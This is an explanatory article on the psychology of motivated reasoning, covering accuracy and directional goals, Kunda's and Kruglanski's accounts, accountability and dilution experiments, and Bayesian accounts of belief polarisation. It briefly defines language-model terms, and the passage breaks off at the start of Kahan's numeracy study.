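# Directional and accuracy goals: what the psychology of motivated reasoning explains about language models

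## What are directional goals and accuracy goals?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a wish, preference or goal about its outcome. Social psychologists distinguish between accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and directional goals, where the person wants to reach a particular one. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, do something similar, and they borrow much of their vocabulary from this older work on people.

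A surveyor reports that an old house has a sound roof, damp in one wall and wiring from the 1970s, and that four neighbouring houses of the same age have stood without trouble. A couple who already want the house read about the damp, remember an uncle who lived with worse for forty years, and take the neighbours' houses as good evidence about this one. A valuer whom the bank pays to get the price right reads the same report, looks up the usual cost of fixing such damp, and wonders whether four houses are enough to go by. The couple and the valuer draw on different memories and apply different rules about what counts as evidence, though none of them lies or misreads the report.

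### Kunda's account

The psychologist Ziva Kunda built her theory on such differences. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a reasoning task. She left aside how the mind represents such a wish, which makes the definition easier to try on something other than a person.

Her central claim is that both goals affect reasoning in the same way, by changing which beliefs people call to mind and which strategies they use on a problem. With an accuracy goal, people use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, while with a directional goal they use the ones they consider most likely to yield the conclusion they want. Because people with an accuracy goal rely on their own judgment of what is appropriate, someone who badly wants to be right but has a poor idea of how to weigh evidence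 will apply that idea more diligently.

Kunda proposed that people with a directional goal try to be rational and to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find the evidence for it. This is the justification constraint. If the surveyor had found the foundations sinking, even the couple would probably have given up the house. People who reason this way keep up what Kunda called, borrowing the phrase from Pyszczynski and Greenberg, an "illusion of objectivity". The reasons they weigh may be true, but they don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, that they would have consulted a different part if they had wanted a different conclusion, and that on another day they might have made an equally good case for the opposite view. Kunda's example is a student who wants to believe she will succeed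 academically and recalls more of her past successes than her failures.

Kunda was also answering critics who had argued in the 1970s that a wish isn't needed to explain why people reach flattering conclusions, because people may simply find them more plausible given what they already believe (a cold explanation). Part of her reply was to describe, step by step, how wanting a conclusion affects reasoning, so that experimenters could look for those steps.

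### Kruglanski's account

Kunda credits Arie Kruglanski's work with stressing the distinction between the two goals. In *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004), Kruglanski observes that the thinking behind a judgement "has no natural or unique point of termination". One could always look for one more fact. But people have to act, so at some point they close the question and stop considering alternatives, which he calls "freezing".

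Goals then affect when a person freezes. Kruglanski sorts goals by whether the person wants to reach an answer or keep the question open, and whether this concerns any answer or one in particular. Wanting one particular answer is a directional goal. Fear of a wrong answer, which he calls fear of invalidity, keeps the question open for longer and corresponds to an accuracy goal. His scheme also includes the wish for a firm answer, whatever it is, which Kunda's two categories leave out. For example, an air traveller wants to know her departure gate but doesn't mind which gate it is.

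The two theories agree that a goal affects which information a person considers, but they differ over how. In Kruglanski's model, as Kunda reads it, people with different goals have essentially the same sequence of thoughts but stop at different points. Kunda accepts that people can stop early or late, and adds that a goal can lead them directly to different beliefs and rules. In the house example, freezing would mean that the couple and the valuer start with the same thoughts in the same order, and the couple stop at the first comforting one. If Kunda is right, comforting precedents may never occur to the valuer, however long he thinks.

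Either process could produce the same final judgement, so telling them apart requires some record of which thoughts came first. Kunda had a little evidence of this kind. In experiments, people recalled memories of a trait sooner if they had learned that the trait was desirable. This favours her version but doesn't rule out a role for stopping. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), by Kruglanski and Donna Webster, treats the desire for definite knowledge as a trait that varies between people but can also be brought on by a situation. The desire has two parts, an urge to reach an answer soon ("seizing") and an urge to keep it ("freezing").

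The third goal, wanting a quick, clear answer, is easy to overlook when designing an experiment. In the handbook chapter *Motivated Thinking*, Molden and Higgins class it with the desire for accuracy as nondirectional, since neither favours a conclusion, but report that the two often have opposite effects. People who want accuracy search for longer and consider more alternatives, while those who want a quick answer search less, at least once they have enough information to form an impression. So showing that somebody has no preferred conclusion does not show that they have an accuracy goal.

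### What an accuracy goal does

To give people an accuracy goal, experimenters give them more reason to avoid a wrong judgement without making any one conclusion more attractive. For example, they tell participants that somebody will evaluate their answers or that they will have to justify them to another person. Then they check whether a familiar error gets smaller. They assume that many errors come from haste, so they take a smaller error as a sign of more careful thought.

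Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments of this kind with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They studied the primacy effect (the first things people learn about someone outweigh what they learn later), anchoring (a numerical estimate stays too close to the number it started from) and the use of ethnic stereotypes in marking essays. Kunda reports that participants who expected to be evaluated showed less of each error. Time pressure made such errors worse. Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen, in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985), replicated the primacy result in three experiments. In two of them, they used a new method to make people afraid of error, pointing out how a mistake could harm the person being judged, and this also reduced the primacy effect.

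Expecting scrutiny seems to do more than make people hedge, which could by itself make their judgements look less biased. Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the experiments on accountability (the expectation of having to justify one's views), tested this in 1985. His participants read an essay for or against affirmative action and judged what its author really thought. As Molden and Higgins describe it, participants who knew that the experimenter had told the author which side to take still tended to treat the essay as a sign of the author's own opinion. Those who expected to discuss their impressions afterwards sensibly judged the author to be neutral. But Kunda points out that when authors had plenty of choice about what to write, the accountable readers drew conclusions as strong as everybody else's. If accountability had only made them more cautious, their judgements should have been milder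 in both cases.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, examined people's thinking more directly. Participants read real people's answers to 16 items of a personality questionnaire, wrote down their impressions, and predicted the same people's answers to 16 more. One group expected to remain anonymous. A second group learned before seeing the answers that they would have to justify their responses, and a third learned this only after seeing them. The second group wrote more complex impressions, made more accurate predictions and had a better idea of how accurate they were than the other two.

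The timing result is probably the most useful finding in this literature. Tetlock had also found, in a simulated murder trial in 1983 and again in his 1985 experiment, that a warning given after the evidence but before the judgement had no effect. Kunda takes this to mean that the goal changes how people take information in. If they had only wanted to look careful in front of an audience, the late warning should have worked too, since the audience was the same and they had not yet answered. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the late warning failed. People may already have settled on an impression, or they may have forgotten the details that could have corrected it. Molden and Higgins mention that an accuracy goal cannot restore evidence that has faded from memory.

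### When wanting to be right does not help

Several errors persist however much people want to be right. Kunda gives three conditions for an accuracy goal to reduce a bias: people must have a better strategy, regard it as better, and be able to call it up at will. Hindsight bias, the feeling that what happened was bound to happen, does not meet these conditions. In a 1977 study by Baruch Fischhoff, warning people to resist the bias had no effect, but asking them to explain how things might have turned out otherwise reduced it. Lord, Lepper and Preston found something similar in 1984 with people judging research that contradicted their opinions. Telling them to be objective changed nothing, but asking what they would have said if the same study had come out the other way removed the bias. It seems that giving people a procedure can help when just telling them the aim does not, presumably because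 they already believe they are being objective.

Accuracy also takes effort. Molden and Higgins cite experiments in which the benefit disappeared when participants were short of time or distracted.

The usual way of inducing an accuracy goal can also induce a directional goal by accident. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a nuclear freeze. Some expected to remain anonymous, and others expected to defend their views to a liberal, to a conservative, or to someone whose opinions they did not know. People who knew their listener's views shifted towards them, while those who did not know thought in a more complex and self-critical way, as if preparing for objections from any side. The experimenters also varied whether participants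 stated their position before or after writing out their thoughts, and those who stated it first spent their effort defending it.

So telling people "you will have to justify this" can give them different goals. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." According to him, accountability helps when it comes before the decision, when people respect the audience and don't know its views, and when they are under no pressure to defend what they have said or done before.

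People can also have both goals at once. In a 1976 experiment that Kunda discusses, people watched a taped conversation among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, and liked them better. Kunda suggests that they paid more attention because they wanted to know what their date was like, and liked the person better because they wanted their date to be nice.

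### The dilution effect

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, give the clearest case of an accuracy goal making judgement worse. They studied the dilution effect, in which people make weaker predictions from one good piece of evidence when someone adds irrelevant facts.

The participants, 160 students, predicted the grade average of a student named Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that he described himself as cheerful, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80 per cent of raters had judged each of these extra facts worthless for predicting grades. The experimenters told all participants that the average grade was about 3.0 and that they could ignore any information they found useless. They then measured how far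 each prediction was from 3.0.

| What participants knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours plus evidence pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours plus evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

*Mean distance of the predicted grade from the average of 3.0, from Tetlock and Boettger.*

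Irrelevant facts cut predictions by a little under half among students who weren't held accountable, and nearly eliminated them among students who were. For the accountable students, facts about tennis and cheerfulness weakened the predictions almost as much as real contrary evidence did. Hedging doesn't explain this, because accountable students made slightly more extreme predictions than the others when they had only the study hours, and more extreme ones again when all the evidence pointed one way. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the students estimated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

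The students' notes suggest that they went wrong by working hard to find meaning in irrelevant facts. One took the short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would be bad for grades, and another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the extra dilution among accountable students shrank but did not disappear when Tetlock and Boettger controlled for how complex each student's notes were. Each figure in the table also comes from only about twenty students, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. But the direction was the same in both tasks, and it is the one Kunda's definition would lead one to expect. People with an accuracy goal use the strategy they think is best, and these students apparently thought it was best to use all the information they had.

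### Terms for language models

A language model is a neural network that developers first train on a very large body of text by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ₋₁, the network computes a probability *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. To produce text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. In this first stage of training, the model learns how text of a given kind tends to continue, and no conclusion is rewarded for being true or welcome.

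The prompt is the text that a model receives before it starts to write, which may include a question, documents and the earlier part of a conversation. The system prompt is the part, usually placed before the user's words, where the developer or the company offering the service gives standing instructions, such as a role to play. An experimenter can put a goal in the system prompt or elsewhere in the prompt, before or after the evidence. Most current models process a prompt from left to right, so an early sentence can affect how the model processes a later one, but not the reverse. One large difference from Tetlock's participants is that the evidence is normally still in the prompt, word for word, when the model begins its answer.

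In reward training, a later stage, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a person, another model, or a checker, such as a program that tests whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. That kind of checker favours correct answers, while human raters favour whatever they like, which may be the correct answer or one that agrees with them.

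A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model computes each token from the text before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer. But something else in the prompt may already have settled the answer, and then the chain of thought is a rationalisation, a set of reasons for a conclusion that has another cause. A chain of thought is somewhat like the students' notes that Tetlock and Boettger read, in that it gives researchers evidence about the process but can also mislead them.

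A search-using agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model writes a search query, the software runs it and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then writes another query, opens a page or answers. What the model writes affects which evidence reaches the prompt and when the search ends.

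## How do people reach the conclusions they want?

In Kunda's account, a person who wants a conclusion first searches memory for support and builds a theory from what they find. They then examine unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence, and accept the conclusion if the case for it seems good enough. Most experiments test only one of these steps, and some steps have better evidence than others.

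In *Hot Cognition* (1987), Thagard and Kunda wrote most of the sequence as a computer program, which forced them to be exact about it. The program represents a person called Sandra by a list of attributes (she drinks coffee) and a list of motives with priorities (she wants to be healthy). Suppose it is given examples of several coffee drinkers with a certain disease and evaluates the rule that coffee drinkers get the disease. It first checks how the rule would affect Sandra's motives. If the rule doesn't matter to her, the program counts the examples and accepts the rule once there are enough. If the rule would be good news, the program searches memory for more supporting examples and lowers the number it requires. If the rule would be bad news, it searches for counterexamples and raises the number. If the evidence still meets the higher threshold, the program accepts the rule and lowers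 the priority of Sandra's motive to be healthy.

The program shows that these steps are enough to produce biased conclusions, but not that people follow them. Thagard and Kunda admitted that they had no direct evidence for the shifting threshold.

### The wish and the search of memory

In 1987, Kunda tested whether people's wishes affect how they judge evidence, using an article that claimed caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy caffeine users might already have had different beliefs about caffeine, so Kunda also gave the article to men, who presumably held the same beliefs but were not threatened by the claim. Among the men, heavy and light users did not differ in how convincing they found the article. The difference among the women also disappeared when the article described only a mild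 risk. People seem to have resisted the evidence only when they had a serious personal stake in it.

The best evidence on memory comes from experiments by Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990). Their participants read invented research showing that either introverts or extraverts were more successful in study and work. In one experiment, they then listed memories of their own behaviour that bore on the trait. Those who had read that introverts were more successful listed more memories of introverted behaviour, and were more likely to list one first. In another experiment, participants had to produce memories of each kind, and were quicker to recall memories of the desirable trait.

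Kunda thought a biased search best explained both which memories people listed and the difference in speed, though she called the case for it "by no means ironclad". People might list flattering memories just to make a good impression, but that wouldn't easily explain the difference in speed, and while emotion might slow people down, it wouldn't explain which memories they listed.

What people already knew about themselves limited the effect. Sanitioso and colleagues also selected people who were clearly extraverted or introverted and gave them similar articles. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when extraversion was the desirable trait, but whichever trait was desirable, the extraverts rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. An extravert who wants to be an introvert can recall a few quiet evenings at home, but also remembers going to many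 parties.

Later work suggests that memory often matters less than Kunda supposed. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) cites a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which people remembered welcome information slightly better than unwelcome information, though the effect varied a great deal between studies. One likely reason the effect was small is that remembering an unwelcome fact can help a person prepare an answer to it. But the meta-analysis was about how well people remember information they were given, while Sanitioso's experiments were about which episodes from their own lives come to mind. The effect on those personal memories could still be stronger.

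Kunda suggested that a wish may also bias a search merely by leading people to ask themselves a particular question, such as "Am I extraverted?" People generally test an idea by looking for cases that fit it, even when they have no stake in the answer, as in Peter Wason's rule-discovery task. When Sanitioso asked people whether they were extraverted, they recalled more extraverted things about themselves than people he asked about introversion. In a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, asking people for reasons against their answers to general-knowledge questions lowered their confidence. Asking for reasons in favour left it unchanged, presumably because they had already thought of such reasons.

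If this is right, people's wishes determine which question they ask, and they then answer it with ordinary thinking. Kunda also considered a stronger version, in which a motivated person keeps asking hostile questions (is the method faulty, is the researcher incompetent, are the results weak?) until one gives them a reason to reject the unwelcome conclusion. She said the experiments of the time could not distinguish between the two versions.

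### Building a theory

Memories rarely settle a question without some general belief that connects them to the conclusion, and people can make up such a belief for the purpose. In an experiment by Klein and Kunda in 1989, participants expected to play a history quiz and saw a man answer a sample of questions perfectly. Some expected him to be their partner and others their opponent. The partners rated his knowledge of history more highly than the opponents did. The opponents thought that the average student was better at such quizzes and that luck played a larger part in them, and both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive. The experimenters had assigned these roles, so the two groups had no reason to differ beforehand in their beliefs about quizzes.

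People construct similar theories about themselves. Kunda found in 1987 that they tended to think their own characteristics were especially good for a happy marriage or for academic success. That could be an honest mistake, since people know more about how their own characteristics have helped them. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman therefore varied the pressure on people's self-esteem in *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (1995). In three studies, participants tended to give self-serving theories of success only when they were under such pressure. This is easier to explain if the theories serve a wish than if they only reflect what people know about themselves.

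### Checking unwelcome evidence

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) gave people a medical self-test for an invented enzyme deficiency. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper and watched for a colour change that never came. Half had learned that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and half that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got bad news took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

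In a later experiment, Ditto and colleagues (1998) told people that they had tested positive for an enzyme and varied the test's false-positive rate. As Molden and Higgins describe it, people who thought the enzyme was bad for them largely dismissed the test when the rate was 10 per cent, and rated the result only somewhat more valid when it was 0.05 per cent. People who thought the enzyme was good for them rated the test as highly valid in both cases, and seem not to have considered the false-positive rate at all. So people can make mistakes about welcome news because they don't think about it enough, and may be more careful with bad news.

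In the most famous experiment on this step, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method produced which finding, so neither side could be reacting to the method alone. The students read criticisms of each study, then rated how convincing the study was on a scale from −8 to 8.

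Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got much the same pattern.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that it deters | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

*Mean ratings of how convincing each study was, from Guess and Coppock.*

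The 1979 experiment is famous for another result, that mixed evidence apparently drove the two sides further apart. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become less favourable, by 1.7. Guess and Coppock got this result too, but argue that it doesn't mean what Lord and colleagues thought, because everybody in the original experiment read the same mixture of evidence and there was no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people received for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. They also point out that no replication has found polarisation by measuring attitudes before and after, which is a better method than asking people how much they have changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on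 Attitudes*, likewise concluded that mixed evidence sometimes polarises people, but not often.

People rate a study as worse when they dislike its conclusion, but their beliefs can apparently still shift somewhat towards that conclusion. An experimenter who records only the ratings could easily overestimate how much the bias affects beliefs.

### Choosing what to read

People can also be one-sided when they search for outside information. Kunda mostly left this out of her review because she was interested in reasoning rather than in what people choose to look at, but many other studies cover it. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, see a list of article titles, half on each side, and choose which ones to read. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) combined the available studies in a meta-analysis, *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, and found that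 on average people preferred articles that agreed with them by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.36), a moderate effect. Dolores Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people will look at the other side "one out of three times, or close to that".

The preference was stronger when people were closed-minded, when the question touched their values, and when they held their view with conviction. It was weaker when they felt confident in their view, perhaps because they expected to answer any objection. It was also weaker when the available articles were of low quality, because bad arguments do little to threaten or reassure the reader.

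The preference reversed when the opposing articles were useful for an upcoming task. People who expect to take part in a debate choose more articles from the other side, while people who expect to write an essay defending their view choose more from their own. Hart and colleagues count this as evidence for an accuracy goal. But the debater may want to win, in which case a directional goal has led to a balanced reading list. Hutmacher and colleagues make this point about memory as well as reading. Motivated people have reasons both to avoid unwelcome information and to study it, so neither choice clearly shows their goal. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore regard the evaluation of evidence as the clearest case of motivated reasoning.

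Most of these experiments also assume that people want their existing opinion to be true. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* (2022) describes a possible exception. People who had received a suggestion that their health was at risk tended to choose reassuring information, possibly even when it contradicted their own opinion. The paper describes this conclusion as tentative. If it holds up, what people want to be true may affect their choice of information more than their existing opinion does.

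### The justification constraint

Under Kunda's justification constraint, people need reasons to believe what they want to believe. A simpler theory, in which wanting something to be true directly causes people to believe it and they think of reasons afterwards, could explain much of the evidence above. But making reasons necessary leads to predictions about when motivated reasoning should be strong and when it should fail.

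Motivation should influence conclusions most where the evidence is ambiguous, since almost any conclusion can then find some support. Most people think they are better than average in many ways, and Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found in 1989 that this tendency is stronger for vague traits than for precise ones. A vague trait such as sensitivity lets each person choose a definition that makes them above average. When the experimenters gave people a specific definition of each trait, the tendency shrank. This is some of the best evidence that people can reach the conclusions they want only when they can justify them, because people presumably wanted to be above average just as much with the definition as without it, and only the available justifications had changed.

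Motivated reasoning should also fail when people have too little information to build a case. In 1988, Omoto and Borgida had white men read about a white woman whom some of them expected to date. Those who expected a date paid her more attention but, unlike the participants in the 1976 dating experiment, did not like her any better. They knew only her preferences in food, colours and the like, and Kunda suggests that this was too little to build a case for liking her. However, Kunda was comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

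Thomas Gilovich's 1983 study of sports fans shows people using a justification when one is available. Fans of a losing team regained faith in it and thought it more likely to win a rematch when experimenters reminded them of a fluke in the game. When there had been no fluke, they lost some of their faith. Fans of the winning team hardly reacted to the reminder.

A wish should have no effect when the evidence is decisive, but experiments have mostly shown that people yield only partly to good evidence. In Klein and Kunda's quiz study, the man's opponents admitted that he was better than average but rated him lower than his future partners did. His perfect score covered only a few questions, so it wasn't decisive. Hutmacher and colleagues cite research by Redlawsk and others in 2010 suggesting that people who meet overwhelming contrary evidence reach a tipping point and change their minds.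 That point probably depends on the person and the subject.

A result from 1951 fits the constraint poorly. Marks asked children whether they expected to draw a picture card from a pack. The children knew what proportion of the cards had pictures, which left them little room to argue for the answer they wanted. Even so, more of them expected a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. Kunda replied that they may have had the right probability in mind but interpreted it generously, as a 60 per cent chance can seem either slightly or fairly likely. Another possible explanation is that the proportion doesn't determine the next card, so they could guess either way.

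Hutmacher and colleagues describe another explanation of why wishful thinking has limits, Christopher Carpenter's suggestion that people indulge in it only as far as the practical demands of life allow. For example, running a race will test someone's belief that he is a great athlete. On this view, bias should shrink when mistakes have serious consequences, even if plausible excuses are easy to find, whereas if Kunda is right, it should shrink when the excuses run out, even if mistakes have no consequences. Most of the experiments above don't distinguish these explanations, because participants usually lose nothing by being wrong.

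### Do the reasons cause the conclusion?

The constraint also implies that a justification helps cause the conclusion and is not just a rationalisation. To test this, experimenters have to interfere with the justification and see whether the conclusion changes.

Specifying the meaning of a trait is one way to do this, and distracting people is another. Molden and Higgins report that people became substantially less critical of unfavourable evidence when Ditto and colleagues gave them a second task to occupy their minds. They presumably disliked the news as much as before, so their usual scepticism seems to depend on finding objections rather than coming directly from the wish.

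In most of the memory experiments, people recalled their memories before anyone asked how they currently saw themselves. This order makes it less likely that they were defending an answer they had already given, though they could still have settled on one privately.

Kunda found further support in a detail of the death-penalty experiment. The students saw the result of each study before they saw its details and criticisms. When they had read only the result, both groups said that they had moved in the direction of that result. For example, supporters reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty after a result showing no deterrence. Once they had read the details and criticisms, the same study left them 0.7 points more in favour. Kunda concluded that people will refute unwelcome evidence if they can, and will otherwise believe it.

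Guess and Coppock repeated this part of the experiment and got a different result. Supporters of the death penalty barely moved after seeing the unwelcome result alone (0.2 points in favour), and opponents moved 0.4 points further against it after seeing the result that favoured it. The criticisms added little to the distance between the groups. People in 2014 may have already known the usual objections to such research, or they may not have needed any. These figures are weak evidence either way because participants reported how much their own views had changed, but the original result no longer gives much support to the constraint.

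Kunda herself warned that limits on a bias are only indirect evidence of how it works. A person who moves only part of the way towards a desired view may have looked for reasons and found few, or may have compromised between wanting the new view and wanting to keep the old one.

### Mercier and Sperber's alternative

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain one-sided reasoning differently in their 2011 article *Why Do Humans Reason?* They argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge the arguments others offer. Someone trying to persuade has little use for opposing arguments, so Mercier and Sperber expect people to produce one-sided arguments even when they reason alone. On this view, the bias is part of how reasoning normally works, and others in a discussion correct for it by raising the objections the speaker left out.

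Kunda describes people as reasoning as if they had to persuade an audience, and Mercier and Sperber can explain why they do. The two accounts differ over what triggers the bias. Kunda attributes it to a wish for a particular conclusion, while Mercier and Sperber think having a position to defend is enough. They therefore expect people to argue one-sidedly for their answer to a logic puzzle even when they don't care what the answer is. They also expect people to be drawn to whichever option is easiest to defend, which may not be the one they would otherwise have wanted.

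Mercier and Sperber also expect people to be lazy about the quality of their own arguments but reasonably demanding and fair in judging other people's, since a listener who rejected every good argument would learn nothing. They therefore predict that groups who disagree and discuss a problem will do much better than people working alone, and they cite experiments with logic puzzles in which this happens. Kunda's theory doesn't make this prediction. If everyone in a group wants the same conclusion, both accounts would predict that discussion makes things worse.

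Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested the laziness claim in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. Later they judged arguments that were presented as other people's. One was their own, but the experimenters had switched the answers so that it seemed to support a rival view. More than half of the people who did not notice rejected their own argument, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Participants had no obvious reason to want one answer to a puzzle rather than another, which favours Mercier and Sperber. A defender of Kunda could reply that people generally want to have been right, so they would want any answer they took to be theirs to be correct.

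The caffeine experiment is harder to explain with Mercier and Sperber's theory alone. Men and women who drank a lot of caffeine had much the same habit to defend, but only the women resisted the article, and only when the danger was serious. A need for arguments explains that difference only if something else, such as fear for one's health, decides which position a person takes. Both theories could be partly right, since people's wishes may often determine which side they take, and their habits of argument may then lead them to defend it.

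### What remains unknown

Hutmacher and colleagues think the basic effect is robust, but that psychologists understand its causes much less well. Psychologists don't know, for instance, whether every case involves a threat to how people see themselves. A coffee drinker may resist bad news about coffee because they enjoy drinking it, or because being a coffee drinker has become part of who they are. Some researchers have found similar biases in simple learning tasks that don't involve the self, but it is unclear whether these have the same cause.

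It is also unclear whether people mainly think differently about unwelcome evidence or mainly think about it more. Kunda and Kruglanski disagree on a similar question. Ditto's experiments suggest that people think more, but they could easily do both, and most studies have recorded only the final judgement.

Psychologists also disagree about whether wishes affect the last step, when people revise a belief after considering the evidence. Some experiments suggest that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after equally informative bad news, but critics argue that the design of those experiments could produce the difference by itself. Sommer and others (2024) have proposed that wishes cannot affect this step. On this view, people influence their beliefs only indirectly, by choosing what evidence to look at and how hard to look for flaws in it.

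## How can a wish be told apart from a prior belief?

In 1975, the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross reviewed the evidence that people take credit for their successes and blame their failures on something else. They found some support for the claim about success and very little for the claim about failure, and doubted that a wish to look good was needed to explain either pattern. People mostly attempt things they expect to succeed at, so it is reasonable for them to credit their own actions when they succeed and to look for something that interfered when they fail. For example, a student who has had good marks in history for years and then fails one exam has some reason to suspect that the exam was flawed.

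Kunda had to answer this cold explanation, which is hard to refute because wishes and beliefs usually go together. The student wants to be good at history and also has years of marks suggesting that she is. In 1982, Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi concluded that existing experiments could not settle the dispute, since each side could adjust its theory to fit almost any result. Kunda's caffeine experiment partly avoided this problem, but only if men and women had the same beliefs about caffeine.

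### What a reader without a wish would do

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for how a person should change their mind if they care only about the truth. Take a hypothesis *H* and some new evidence *D*:

odds of *H* after *D* = odds of *H* before *D* × *P*(*D* | *H* true) / *P*(*D* | *H* false)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the evidence fits the hypothesis than its denial. Bayes' rule doesn't include anyone's desires, but two people who follow it can still disagree about how good a study is.

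Suppose a reader thinks it 80 per cent likely that the death penalty deters murder. She believes that half of the studies are sound and get the right answer nine times in ten, and that the other half are so poor that they are as likely to be wrong as right. She then reads a study that finds no deterrence. Given what she believes, a sound study had a 26 per cent chance of finding this (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and a poor one had a 50 per cent chance. So she should now think it only 34 per cent likely that the study is sound (0.26 / 0.76). A second reader, who first thought deterrence 20 per cent likely, should put the same study's chance of being sound at 60 per cent.

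Both readers should also become less confident that the death penalty deters, the first going from 80 to 63 per cent and the second from 20 to 10. This is close to what Guess and Coppock found in their death-penalty experiments. Either a wish or a prior belief could produce this pattern.

Prior beliefs can even make people disagree more after they see the same evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two imaginary readers, Alice and Bob, who each read one study finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both assume that a study has a 90 per cent chance of getting the right answer if the expert consensus is correct. If the consensus is wrong, they assume that the researchers' bias works against the correct result, so that a study is equally likely to come out either way. Alice thinks it 80 per cent likely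 that the death penalty deters crime, but only 20 per cent likely that the experts agree with her. Bob's figures are the reverse, so he also thinks the experts probably disagree with him.

Given Alice's beliefs, a study is 3.2 times as likely to find deterrence if the death penalty deters as if it doesn't. A study is only about twice as likely to find no deterrence if the death penalty doesn't deter as if it does, because she can readily explain that result by the experts' bias. Bob's ratios are the other way round.

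| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After only the study finding no deterrence | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| After only the study finding deterrence | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| After both studies | 0.88 | 0.12 |

*Probability that the death penalty deters murder, calculated from the assumptions in Jern and colleagues.*

Either study alone moves Alice and Bob in the same direction, but the two together move them apart. This is partly because conflicting results are a sign that the consensus is wrong, and Alice and Bob have opposite ideas of what the consensus is.

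The example reproduces most of what Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in 1979, including the changes after each study. The exception is that supporters of the death penalty who read the favourable study first became slightly more convinced after reading the unfavourable one, whereas Alice's confidence would drop from 0.93 to 0.88. Jern and colleagues point out that the original report gave no measure of how much individuals varied, so this difference may mean little. They claim only that the 1979 results can't rule out the possibility that the students reasoned like Alice and Bob.

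They also proved that the same evidence can never move two people in opposite directions if they agree on how the evidence depends on the hypothesis and their other beliefs bear on the evidence only through that hypothesis. It can if another factor also affects the evidence, as the experts' opinion does here. In simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, readers moved apart in about 5 to 12 per cent of cases, so polarisation among rational readers is uncommon but not extremely rare.

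A prior belief can't justify becoming more confident whatever the evidence turns out to be, because that violates Bayes' rule. Alice would have dropped to 0.54 if both studies had found no deterrence, and the average of her possible updated beliefs, weighted by how likely she thinks each set of results is, is exactly the 0.80 she started with. But an experimenter who sees how a participant responds to only one set of results can't tell whether the participant would have changed their mind after a different set.

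### Skin cream and gun control

One way to keep prior beliefs out is to ask a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on the reader's beliefs about the world. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) did this with an arithmetic problem in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They wanted to know why Americans disagree about politically charged facts even when good evidence is available. If people disagree because they lack the skill to understand the evidence, those who are good with numbers should disagree less, but they might disagree more if people use their skill to protect the beliefs of their political group.

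About 1,100 American adults took a numeracy test and then looked at results from an invented experiment. For some, the experiment was a trial of a skin cream.

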